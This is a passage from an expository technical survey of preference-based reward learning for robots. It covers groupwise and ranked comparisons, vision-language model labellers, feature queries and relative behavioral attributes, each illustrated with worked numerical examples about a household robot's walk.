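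The program then turns this judgement into ordinary comparisons. If a group of eight clips beats a group of five, the program creates eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. An earlier design used all 40 possible pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this screen and ordinary pairwise comparison. They taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, using almost the same written criteria as the contractors in 2017, and spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool. Judging groups produced 86.7% more comparisons on average than judging pairs, and 10.8% of them were wrong, against 12.8% with pairs. Robots trained on the group judgements earned an average reward of 1043, against 648 for those trained on pairs.

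That is 61% more reward for the same human time, but the result is uncertain. Groupwise comparison produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. They also report a 69% improvement from a separate experiment with simulated users, who chose their groups using the true average rewards. A real person has only an impression of which groups are better.

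The simulations help to explain the advantage of groups, much of which comes from producing more comparisons. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of comparisons, the agent learned less from groups chosen by the system than from ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated user did slightly better than pairs, but not significantly. The agent therefore seems to learn less from a comparison derived from a group than from one a person makes directly, unless the person also picks the groups well.

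In their own demonstrations, the researchers taught a double backflip with 1,032 comparisons in 34 minutes, about 30 a minute. Teaching another robot to do the splits took 616 comparisons in 40 minutes, about 15 a minute, which is within the 12 to 20 a minute that contractors managed in 2017.

Groupwise comparison may reduce the time needed for a given result, but it makes the work harder. Participants, who all had half an hour of training first, rated the pairwise tool as easier to use. The participant whose robot earned the highest reward called the pairwise tool "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues say groupwise comparison suits concentrated, well-trained users and fewer than 200 behaviours per round. It might work for a professional labeller, but it demands a lot from someone who wants their robot to walk more quietly.

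### Letting a vision-language model answer

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so it can compare pictures of a robot with a written description of the task. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, gives the model two images at a time. It first prompts the model to analyse them freely, then uses a second call to get its judgement of which one shows more progress. The reward model learns from these answers as if a person had given them.

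Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a study from August 2026, asked whether such a model could rank three, four or five images in a single call. People find long rankings difficult when the differences are small, but a model doesn't get tired. To learn from rankings, the researchers used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model by treating a ranking as a series of choices:

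$$P[\sigma^{(1)}\succ\dots\succ\sigma^{(K)}]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}.$$

Here $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the image in $k$-th place. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring image comes first with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1)\approx0.67$. The second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of the full ranking 2, 1, 0 is about 0.49.

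Rankings can carry much more information than pairs. Three images have six possible orders, so ranking them can give up to 2.6 bits, and ranking five can give up to 6.9. To test whether this helps in practice, Katkuri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller on three Meta-World tasks, with five training runs for each method. The agents first explored without feedback, as in PEBBLE.

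| Source of the reward | Model calls | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of three images per round | 182 | 49% | not tested | not tested |
| Four rankings of four images per round | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four rankings of five images per round | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Four pairs per round, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Four pairs per round, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
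| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

With 182 calls, the agents opened the drawer in 49% of attempts, compared with 89% for 728 calls and 92% for 1,456. The five runs with 182 calls ranged from 0% to 85%. These gaps narrowly missed statistical significance, but there were too few runs to conclude much from that, and the average drop is too large to assume that using fewer calls does no harm.

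The more direct test of rankings fixes the number of calls at 728. Rankings of four images did about as well as pairs on the drawer and the button and somewhat better on the door. But the results varied too much between runs for these comparisons to be firm, so the extra information in a ranking did not lead to a clear improvement.

The difference between 182 and 1,456 calls hardly matters for human effort, because none of them takes up a person's time. Somebody instead has to describe what progress looks like, such as how far the drawer has opened. Katkuri and colleagues also had to try several camera positions, make the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view, and choose tasks in which progress is visible. The models they tested struggled with grasping, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test.

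This version would suit the robot owner's request poorly. It works from single images, and one frame doesn't show how softly a foot lands. It also needs a written goal, which an owner who knows the right gait only by sight could not supply.

### Reusing answers from other tasks

All the methods so far collect new answers for each new task. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) instead reuses comparisons that people made on earlier tasks. The researchers argue that some preferences apply widely. In most robot-arm tasks, for example, people like the arm to approach objects efficiently and handle them steadily.

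The system first learns from old tasks, using 100 human comparisons for each. One neural network turns every clip into a list of numbers, and the difference between two lists represents a comparison. Another network compresses these differences so that comparisons from different tasks end up close together if they show a similar contrast in behaviour. For example, the system matched a comparison from a sweeping task with one from a window-closing task, because in both comparisons the agent approached its target more efficiently in the better clip.

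On a new task, the agent produces pairs of clips that nobody has judged. The system matches them to the old comparisons using optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch. It then labels each new pair according to the comparisons matched to it. If 70% of the matching weight comes from cases in which the first clip won, the system labels the new pair "first clip better" with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers that confidence if the pair looks unlike anything in the old data. PEBBLE then trains the agent on these labels, starting from a reward model that has already learned from the old tasks.

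Wang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, usually drawing on two or three old ones. Their agents did at least as well as ones given correct comparisons on the new task by a simulated user. Success fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the old comparisons came from a different type of robot. They also transferred two policies from simulation to a real arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier transfer method, succeeded in 2 attempts at stacking and 1 at moving the object.

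The person teaching the new task answers no questions, but other people have already compared clips from old tasks. When three old tasks were used, graduate students and staff with some experience of robotic manipulation supplied 300 comparisons. Before that, somebody had to train policies of varying quality on the old tasks to produce the clips. As with the agent builder's labelled clips, the effort per task becomes small if many new tasks share the data.

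The method transfers the preferences of the people who gave the original answers. This works well for tasks like closing a drawer, where almost everyone agrees on what counts as doing it well. It is less useful when owners want different things from the same robot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet handle preferences about an aspect of behaviour absent from all the old tasks. For example, if nobody had chosen clips for their softness, the robot could not learn from those choices that its owner cares about softness.

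### The reason behind the choice

None of these methods lets the person explain an answer, so the system still has to infer from further comparisons which difference between the clips mattered. SENIOR can make the clips easier to compare, and experimental design can find a pair that distinguishes between two explanations if somebody has listed the right features. When a person sorts eight clips into the better group, the system still has to infer what the eight have in common.

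In RL-VLM-F, the vision-language model writes an analysis of the two images before it chooses. The analysis is something like a reason for the choice, but the reward model learns only from the choice.

After training, Wang and colleagues found signs in their data of why people preferred some clips. In the preferred clips, the agent tended to make more progress towards the object, take a more direct path and, to a lesser degree, move more smoothly. The researchers had to define and measure these three properties themselves. The people comparing the clips may have known they were choosing the smoother movement, but they could only answer that one clip was better or that they had no preference.

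## Feature queries: asking which property decided the choice

A system can try to infer the reason for a choice from further comparisons, or it can ask the user directly. Basu and colleagues tried asking, using a simulated self-driving car. The user sees two ways of driving through the same traffic and says which they prefer. They then pick, from a list of seven, the feature most responsible for the difference. This second question is called a feature query, and the two questions together make up a "rich query".

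### From answers to weights

The seven features measure how close the car is to the centre of its lane, how close it is to the edge of the road, whether it points along the road, how far it stays from other cars, how fast it goes, whether it keeps to the right-hand lane and whether it reverses. The reward is a weighted sum of these, so learning somebody's driving style means learning seven weights, $\theta$.

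The system gives every candidate set of weights a probability and updates these probabilities after each answer. If the user gives answer $a$ to query $q$, its belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta,q).$$

Suppose two equally likely candidates remain, a cautious driver and a hurried one. The user picks the clip with the wider gap between cars, which a cautious driver would do 90% of the time and a hurried one 30%. The probability of "cautious" rises to 0.75. The user then names distance to other cars as the reason. If a cautious driver would say that 60% of the time and a hurried one 10%, the probability rises to about 0.95.

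This update requires a model of how people answer each question. For the comparison, Basu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward difference multiplied by a rationality coefficient, $\beta^c$. The higher it is, the less often the person picks the worse clip. For the feature query, they use

$$P(f\mid\theta,q)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta^f\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta^f\,\theta_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|\big)},$$

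where $\Delta\Phi_f$ is the difference between the two clips in feature $f$, and $\beta^f$ says how reliably people name the right feature. People are therefore likely to name a feature if they care about it and the clips differ in it. Somebody who cares most about speed will probably name something else if both cars drive equally fast. (Taken literally, the formula also makes people unlikely to name a feature with a negative weight. When the researchers fitted it to real answers, they used absolute values, which avoids this problem.)

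In the model, the two answers are independent given the weights, so a user can pick the wrong clip and still name the right feature.

The system chooses its next question by searching a pool of 7,000 prepared queries for the one that should remove the most candidate weights. Each answer removes a share $1-P$ of a candidate's probability, where $P$ is the probability of that answer under that candidate. With perfect answers, a comparison that splits the candidates evenly removes half of them. A rich query has $2\times7=14$ possible answers, so at best it removes 13 out of every 14.

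### How many bits a reason adds

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and naming one of seven features adds at most $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits, so a rich query provides at most about 3.8 bits. Picking out one set of weights from a million would take at least 20 perfect comparisons, but could take as few as six perfect rich queries.

Real answers carry much less information, because people are not always sure of their reasons. Suppose a user gives distance to other cars a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.4, and the clips differ by one unit in each but not in the other five features. With $\beta^f$ set to 2.5, as in Basu and colleagues' simulations, the user names distance with probability 0.49, speed with probability 0.18, and one of the five features that don't differ with probability 0.33. The user's uncertainty about which feature to name is then about 2.2 bits. If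 every plausible set of weights left the user this unsure, the feature answer could add only about 0.6 of a bit.

Larger differences between the clips make the user's reason clearer. If the clips differed by three units in distance and speed, the user would name distance 94% of the time. But if the clips clearly differ in only two features, a sensible user will name one of them, so the answer gives at most one bit of information.

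A longer list of features doesn't necessarily help either. *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (Gopalakrishnan and Soni, 2020) simulates a user who rates items and says which of each item's features they like or dislike. Each item has only four of 200 possible features, and the user cares about roughly one feature in ten, so about two thirds of randomly chosen items would contain nothing the user has an opinion on.

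### The driving experiments

Basu and colleagues first ran simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. When the simulated users answered perfectly, rich queries beat comparisons on all four measures of accuracy. The advantage was largest in the probability the system gave to the true weights and smallest in how closely its single best guess matched them. The car also lost less true reward when it drove by the learned weights in new situations.

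Rich queries also outperformed comparisons alone when the simulated users made mistakes. But the researchers made one group's comparisons more reliable than the other's, based on a pilot with real people, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the feature answers. Another test varied only how well the simulated users named features. When they named features at random, the system did about as well as with comparisons alone, so random answers wasted the user's effort but didn't spoil what the system learned from the choices.

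In a test with one set of true weights, letting users answer "I don't know" to the feature query raised the probability that the system gave to those weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. Basu and colleagues then had the system predict which questions users would skip, so that it could avoid them. To their surprise, the probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that this model of skipping works badly with their rule for choosing questions.

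Ten students with at least a year's driving experience then each answered 20 comparisons and 20 rich queries. The system learned one set of weights from each type of question, and the students compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned from rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether they would like to ride in the car and on its balance of safety and efficiency.

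Students got the same number of rich and plain queries, but each could give up to 40 answers to the rich ones and only 20 to the plain ones. The study therefore shows that asking for a reason adds something useful to a comparison, but not that it adds more than a second comparison would. The students didn't seem to resent the extra question, and rated the feature queries 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness.

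### Why people compared more reliably

In the pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for people who only compared clips and 5.65 for people who also answered feature queries, a difference they had not expected. If one clip is better by half a point, someone with a coefficient of 1.6 picks it 69% of the time, compared with 94% for someone with a coefficient of 5.65.

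Their main explanation is that the two groups saw different clips. The system prefers rich queries whose clips differ in only a few features, because this makes the reason more informative. Such clips may also be easier to compare. The participants gave some credit to the question itself, rating the statement that feature queries had improved their ability to compare an average of 6.0 out of 7.

The pilot involved only a few people and can't separate these explanations. The difference matters because a system can choose easier clips without asking for reasons, as Bıyık and colleagues' robot does.

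Merker and colleagues later separated the two in a similar study of 12 people, varying how clips were chosen independently of whether the robot told people which feature to look at. Naming the feature made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload, but how clips were chosen had no effect on workload. This suggests that directing people's attention to a feature helps in itself. However, easier answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and the robot named the feature before people chose, whereas Basu and colleagues asked people for it afterwards.

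### Learning from what people don't mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use the features a person doesn't mention when explaining a choice. If somebody says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system infers that its weight didn't matter.

Their method has two parts. The first asks people to compare individual features as well as whole examples, with questions like "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" The reward is a sum of separate rewards for each feature, so the system can apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each feature answer too. Training minimises a mixture of the two losses,

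$$\text{loss}=(1-\beta)\,\text{loss}_{\text{examples}}+\beta\,\text{loss}_{\text{features}},$$

where $\beta$ is now a mixing weight and not a rationality coefficient. A value of 0.5 worked best.

The second part creates extra training data by swapping the values of features that the user did not mention. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two options described by two numbers each, $a_1=(0,1)$ and $a_2=(10,2)$. The first number might be the amount of poison in a mushroom. The user prefers $a_1$ and says the first feature was the important one. The system then swaps the second numbers to get $(0,2)$ and $(10,1)$, and records that the user would prefer $(0,2)$.

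With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the user's actual choice tells the system only that

$$10w_1+w_2<0.$$

This is true of a user who dislikes poison, but also of one with weights of 1 and −20, who rather likes poison and strongly dislikes the second feature. The invented pair adds

$$10w_1-w_2<0,$$

which rules that user out. Both inequalities can hold only if $w_1$ is negative, so the system now knows that the user dislikes poison. Training also pushes $w_2$ towards zero, because for any given $w_1$ the total loss on the two pairs is lowest there.

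The amount of feedback saved grows quickly with the number of features. If a user mentions one feature out of six, there are $2^5-1=31$ ways to swap one or more of the other five, so one answer can produce up to 31 extra training pairs, none of which the user has confirmed.

Peng and colleagues considered letting unmentioned features take any possible value, which would assume that the person never cares about them. They chose instead to swap only the values in the pair being compared, which assumes only that those differences didn't matter in that choice.

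### Mushrooms and flights

The first experiments used imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour, texture and smell, and three possible values for each. Simulated users cared about one, three or all six features. The full method learned accurate rewards from the fewest examples, and plain comparisons did worst. Feature comparisons and swapping each helped on their own. The advantage was largest when users cared about few features, since there were more irrelevant features to ignore.

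The second experiment used flights with eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. Real people in an earlier study had written the descriptions, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of the features that mattered. Across 20 sets of preferences, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone, even though the descriptions were messy.

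Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. Everybody judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. One group only compared the mushrooms, another also compared their features, and the third also described in words which features mattered. The rewards learned from these answers followed the same pattern as in the simulations.

The group that compared features without describing them found the task harder and more frustrating than the group that only compared mushrooms, and took longer. This is unsurprising, since six feature comparisons on top of each choice could raise the total from 30 answers to 210. The group that gave descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. With only 12 people per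 group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort.

These people also had an easier job than a robot owner would, because the researchers gave them the reward functions and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. They could see from the reward functions which features mattered, whereas an owner who dislikes a robot's walk has to work out why.

### When an unmentioned feature still matters

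People may leave out a feature that matters to them because another one mattered more. Suppose an owner prefers one walk to another because it is softer, which is worth three points to them, and because it has smaller steps and a slower pace, worth two points each. The first walk wins by seven points, but the owner's only stated reason is "it's softer". If the system swaps step size and pace between the walks, the softer walk becomes worse by one point ($3-2-2=-1$), but the system records that the owner still prefers it. Even the cautious version of swapping can therefore produce false training data.

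The feature model of Basu and colleagues handles this case better. In that model, "softer" means only that softness probably contributed most to the difference between these two clips. The owner may still care about step size, which another pair of clips can reveal.

People also overlook features they care about, so Merker and colleagues' robot distinguishes neglected features from irrelevant ones. It treats a neglected feature's weight as unknown and asks about it. It assumes a weight near zero only for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task. For a robot carrying coffee, distance to a person might be a neglected feature, while distance to an apple might be irrelevant.

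In simulations where the earlier teaching had neglected a single feature, asking people to concentrate on that feature improved the learned reward quickly at first but then made it worse. The answers showed how people felt about the feature, but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants in the user study noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

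A neglected feature may also be missing from the system's list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to suggest features that would explain a person's demonstration, such as the right height for watering a plant, and to write code that measures them. This helps when a property is common sense and easy to compute, but the softness of a particular robot's walk may not be.

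Some preferences don't divide into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. A preference for a natural-looking walk may be similar.

### Do reasons beat better training?

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a system can sometimes gain as much from better training as from reasons. In 350 comparisons of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving to a goal, people chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". One neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The robot then trained on its ordinary task reward plus a small share of the learned reward.

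The researchers also tried regularisation, a penalty on learned rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. It requires no extra answers from people. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| What the reward model learned from | Learned reward weighted at 0.1 | Learned reward weighted at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
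| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons helped when there was no regularisation. They also raised the preference rate among three judges, who didn't know which policy had produced which path, from 33% to 65% at the lower weight and from 23% to 67% at the higher one. But regularisation alone did at least as well as reasons alone on both success and the judges' ratings. Adding reasons to regularisation raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. The experiment was small, with 30 test runs per method over four layouts, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

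This may be partly because a reason affects the reward only indirectly in Nayak and colleagues' method, by changing the internal representation that the network uses for both predictions. In the driving study, naming speed directly changes the system's estimate of the weight on speed.

### Six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of answers: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, covering walking and swimming robots, a robot arm and highway driving. A program generated 10,000 pieces of feedback for each type.

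The two descriptive types of feedback generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

This is weaker evidence for richer answers than it looks, because "description" has an unusual meaning here. The program sorted the recorded moments into 10,000 groups of similar states and actions, then reported the average true reward of each group. To give the same feedback, a person would have to look at one typical combination of joint angles, speeds and motor commands and say exactly how many points it deserved. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect in practice. Such a number is much more precise than a word like "softer" and can carry far more than one bit.

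The experiment also used large amounts of feedback. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person between 8 and 14 hours. The experiment therefore shows which type of feedback works best when a program supplies plenty of it, but gives little evidence about which is best for someone with ten minutes to spare.

Using every type at once was not reliably better than using one. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type for one running robot, but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker.

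### Why all possible comparisons leave the least ambiguity

A mathematical result from July 2026 seems to favour comparisons. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that after a teacher has given every possible answer of one type, comparisons leave fewer reward functions possible than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

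The proof treats the other types of feedback as special kinds of comparison. A demonstration shows that the best behaviour is better than the alternatives from the same starting point. A correction shows that an improved trajectory is better than the original from the same starting point. Pressing the emergency stop shows that stopping was better than carrying on. Since comparisons can involve any two trajectories, the complete set of comparisons includes all this information and usually more.

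Suppose a robot can cross the hall in 100 ways, all from the same starting point. There are 4,950 possible comparisons between them. An ideal demonstration shows the best crossing, which settles the 99 comparisons that include it. It doesn't directly settle the other 4,851, such as whether the fortieth-best crossing beats the fiftieth. Comparing every pair would settle them all, but a person would have to make each comparison.

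The theorem is therefore about all possible comparisons, not how much the system learns from each answer. When Larian and colleagues limited the teacher to between 1 and 20 answers in a small grid world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every limit. Comparisons came close only at 15 or more answers, but they did better than corrections and emergency stops at every limit.

The choice of comparisons also mattered. In another grid world, where the robot had to avoid lava, randomly chosen comparisons taught it less than emergency stops did. People press the stop button just before the robot enters the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch it. Even unlimited answers can leave it unclear what a person wants if they all come from one environment. For example, if every clip shows a robot walking on thick carpet, it may never learn how much its owner minds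 noisy steps on tiles.

All these results assume a linear reward and a teacher who never makes mistakes. Larian and colleagues did not include feature answers, but similar reasoning applies. If all seven driving features have positive weights, a perfect answer of "distance to other cars" means that distance contributed at least as much to the difference as each of the other six features. One answer therefore gives the system six inequalities between weights. Comparisons could supply the same inequalities one at a time if the car could produce clips that trade distance against each other feature in the right amounts.

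## Relative Behavioral Attributes: how named attributes become a reward

A feature query needs a formula for every property on its list, but a property like the softness of a walk is hard to define that way. Guan and colleagues instead train a neural network to measure softness, using clips that a person has ordered from the heaviest walk to the softest. They call such a property a relative behavioral attribute (RBA). It is relative because the network's scores have no unit and are meaningful only when compared with each other. A clip that scores 3 should look softer than one that scores 1.

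### What the builder does and what the user does

First, the agent builder collects clips of the agent doing the same thing in many ways, such as a household robot crossing a room with long or short steps and with soft or heavy footfalls. The builder labels some of these clips by attribute, and the system uses the labels to train a reward function that takes a description of the desired behaviour as an extra input. Changing this input changes which behaviour the function rewards, so it covers a family of goals, unlike a reward model trained on one person's comparisons.

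The end user's part begins once the reward function is ready. The agent shows a clip of the behaviour that scores best under the current reward. If the user doesn't like it, they name one or more attributes and a direction for each, such as "softness, up" and "step size, down". The system changes the reward's input to match, finds behaviour that scores well under the new reward, and shows another clip. This continues until the user is satisfied. Finding the new behaviour may require training the agent again, a step that later researchers tried to remove.

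Guan and colleagues accept that, in extreme cases, a user who wants an attribute the reward function lacks may have to label the clips.

The method adjusts single skills, such as taking a step, changing lanes or picking something up. The clips don't have to show every combination of attributes, but they should come from an agent with much the same body.

Making the clips may be the harder part of the builder's job. Guan and colleagues scripted some motions by hand and produced others by training agents on elaborate rewards. For the walking robot, they approximated softness from its speed and how fast its feet landed, so they had a rough formula before the network learned to measure it. A builder with a large store of recorded movement would not need such a formula. Public collections exist, such as the Waymo Open Dataset of real traffic, but these experiments used only synthetic clips.

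### From photographs to movement

The idea comes from computer vision, where programs used to treat an attribute, such as smiling, as either present or absent. *Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) pointed out that many faces fall in between. People may disagree about whether the actor Hugh Laurie is smiling in a photograph, but they can agree that he is smiling more than Jared Leto and less than Scarlett Johansson. They would also struggle to agree on how strongly he is smiling, so the training labels record that one face is smiling more than another without giving a degree.

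Parikh and Grauman learned one ranking function per attribute. If $x$ is a list of measurements of an image, the image's strength for attribute $m$ is a weighted sum, $r_m(x)=w_m^\top x$. The weights are trained to give image $i$ a higher score than image $j$ whenever the labels put $i$ above $j$. The learned functions ordered 89% of new pairs correctly for outdoor scenes and 82% for faces. Accuracy was only 80% and 67% with a program trained to detect whether an attribute is present, such as whether a face is smiling, and its confidence used as the attribute's strength, because such a program is not trained to order the images within each group.

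The labels were crude because one colleague ranked eight celebrities on each attribute, and the ranking applied to every photograph of them. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising the person. A test with 18 people gives better evidence that relative descriptions carry more information. They read a computer's description of a photograph and had to pick that photograph out of three, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time. They chose correctly 48% of the time when the description was relative ("more smiling than this face, less than that one") and 34% of the time when it only listed attributes as present or absent.

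A year later, *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2012) used these rankings to let people give feedback on search results. Someone searching for black shoes could ask for shoes like the ones on the screen, "but sportier". The robot's owner wants to give very similar feedback about its walk.

Named attributes are harder to apply to movement than to photographs, partly because some of them, such as softness, exist only over a stretch of movement. Others belong to a single moment, such as the distance to the car behind when a lane change begins. A robot also has to produce something new. A search engine can respond to "sportier" by finding a shoe already in its database, but the robot needs a reward that will train it to walk differently.

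### RBA-Global: measuring every clip

Guan and colleagues built two versions of their system. The first, RBA-Global, trains one network to measure attributes and another to reward behaviour whose measurements match the desired ones.

The measuring network, $f$, looks at one state $s$ at a time, together with a code $e_\alpha$ that identifies the attribute $\alpha$. The strength of the attribute in a clip $\tau$ is the total over its states:

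$$\zeta(\tau,\alpha)=\sum_{s\in\tau} f(s,e_\alpha).$$

The network learns from the builder's orderings through the Bradley-Terry model, with attribute strength in place of reward:

$$P[\tau^1\succ\tau^2\mid\alpha]=\frac{\exp\zeta(\tau^1,\alpha)}{\exp\zeta(\tau^1,\alpha)+\exp\zeta(\tau^2,\alpha)}.$$

Here $\tau^1\succ\tau^2$ means that clip 1 shows more of the attribute, whether or not anybody likes it. If two clips have softness scores of 3 and 1, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the builder ranked the first as softer. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. To keep training stable, Guan and colleagues limit the totals to between −20 and 20.

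The strength is a sum over separate states, so shuffling the frames of a clip would not change it. It can therefore reflect something that happens over time only if the individual states show it. A state can show a hard landing if it records how fast the foot is moving. Trembling is harder to detect from a single instant, so to measure how unsteadily a simulated arm lifts an object, Guan and colleagues joined five consecutive states into one.

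The builder's 200 or so labelled clips, with the orderings among them, were enough for two attributes at once. The number of judgements this requires depends on how the builder orders the clips. Sorting 200 clips by softness, comparing two at a time, would take about 1,250 comparisons even with the best possible sorting method, and sorting them by step size would take as many again. At three to five seconds per comparison, the two sorts together would take between two and three and a half hours. Placing each clip in one of ten bands would take only 400 judgements for both attributes, but would leave the clips within a band unordered. The network can learn from a partial ordering, though less accurately. In *Attribute Pivots for Guiding Relevance Feedback in Image Search*, Kovashka and Grauman (2013) trained photograph rankings on about 200 pairs each, and these rankings agreed with 75% of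 people's judgements on new pairs.

### Turning measurements into a reward

With $k$ attributes, the measuring network describes any clip by a list of $k$ strengths,

$$v(\tau)=\big(\zeta(\tau,\alpha_1),\dots,\zeta(\tau,\alpha_k)\big).$$

The user's wish takes the same form, as a target list $v^*$. The second network is a reward function $r(s,v^*)$ that should give the highest total to clips whose strengths are closest to the target. It learns from comparisons between clips, but the system generates the answers itself. It prefers clip 1 to clip 2 if

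$$\lVert v(\tau^1)-v^*\rVert<\lVert v(\tau^2)-v^*\rVert-\xi,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance and $\xi$ is a small margin. If the two distances differ by less than the margin, it records no preference.

For example, suppose the target is a softness of 6 and a step size of −2. A clip with strengths of 5 and −2 is 1 point away from the target, and a clip with strengths of 6 and 2 is 4 points away, so the system ranks the first clip higher. A third clip at 6 and −3.05 is 1.05 points away. With a margin of 0.1, the system treats it as tied with the first.

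To get targets for training, the system picks a clip at random and uses its measured strengths as $v^*$, so the target describes something the agent can do. It then picks two more clips and labels them by their distance from the first. From 200 clips it can form almost four million triples, and it can add clips that nobody has labelled, because the measuring network can score them too. The reward network trains on these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the sum of $r(s,v^*)$ over each clip.

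The method trains a second network because the distance, which measures how close a clip is to the target, is available only when the clip has ended. With the distance alone, the agent would get one number for a long series of actions and would have trouble working out which of them had helped. The trained reward gives a score at every state. Guan and colleagues could also have trained a policy that takes the target list as an input, without a reward function. They chose a reward because methods other than reinforcement learning can also use it, and because earlier results suggested that learning a reward first is more robust.

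The automatic labels treat one point of softness as equal to one point of step size, although the two scales have no common unit. They also don't record whether a walk looks natural. Guan and colleagues rely on the reward to capture this tacit quality, but the reward network can learn only from the clips in the collection. If all of those clips look natural, they include no example of a walk that has the right softness and step size but looks wrong.

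### A session with the household robot

The user never sees or sets these numbers. The system finds the target by binary search, which halves the range of possible strengths after each answer. For each attribute, it starts with the lowest and highest strengths measured in the builder's clips and shows the user the behaviour for the midpoint. An answer of "softer" rules out everything below the midpoint, and "less soft" rules out everything above it.

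Suppose that softness and step size both run from −10 to 10 and that each range divides into ten bands, two points wide. At night the owner wants a softness between 6 and 8 and a step size between −2 and 0. The session might go like this:

| Clip | Softness still possible | Softness shown | Step size still possible | Step size shown | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 to 10 | 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 | Softer, smaller steps |
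| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | −10 to 0 | −5 | Softer, larger steps |
| 3 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −5 to 0 | −2.5 | Larger steps |
| 4 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 to 0 | −1.25 | Satisfied |

The owner has picked one of 100 combinations by watching four clips. At the third clip they didn't mention softness, so it stayed at 7.5.

With ten bands, four clips are always enough if every answer is correct and the robot's behaviour matches the target. The midpoints that the search can reach within four clips are a sixteenth of the range apart, which is less than the width of a band, so at least one falls inside each band. If all ten bands are equally likely, the search for one attribute takes 2.9 clips on average. Using a hundred bands would raise the maximum to only seven clips.

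Real answers are less reliable. Kovashka and Grauman used a similar search for photographs, asking, for example, whether the shoes a person wanted were more or less feminine than the pair shown. When they discarded every image that an answer ruled out, they lost the right image in 93% of searches, because the computer's estimate of an attribute often differs from what a person sees. They therefore kept all the images and used each answer only to make some less probable. With this change, a user could typically find the exact image among about 15,000 in 12 rounds, compared with 21 for a standard method.

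The robot's search should be more forgiving because the owner needs a walk that is close enough, not one exact clip. Suppose their ideal softness is 4.5 and they mistakenly ask for "softer" at 5. The search will then look between 5 and 10, and "less soft" answers will bring it back towards 5, half a point from the ideal. A careless answer to the first clip does more damage because it discards the half of the range that contains the ideal. Guan and colleagues describe no way to reopen a discarded half, so an owner who made such a mistake or changed their mind would have to start again.

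The owner may also want a softer walk than any in the builder's collection. The system can try targets above the highest strength it has measured, but it then has no upper limit, so it can't search by halving the range.

### RBA-Local: one small change at a time

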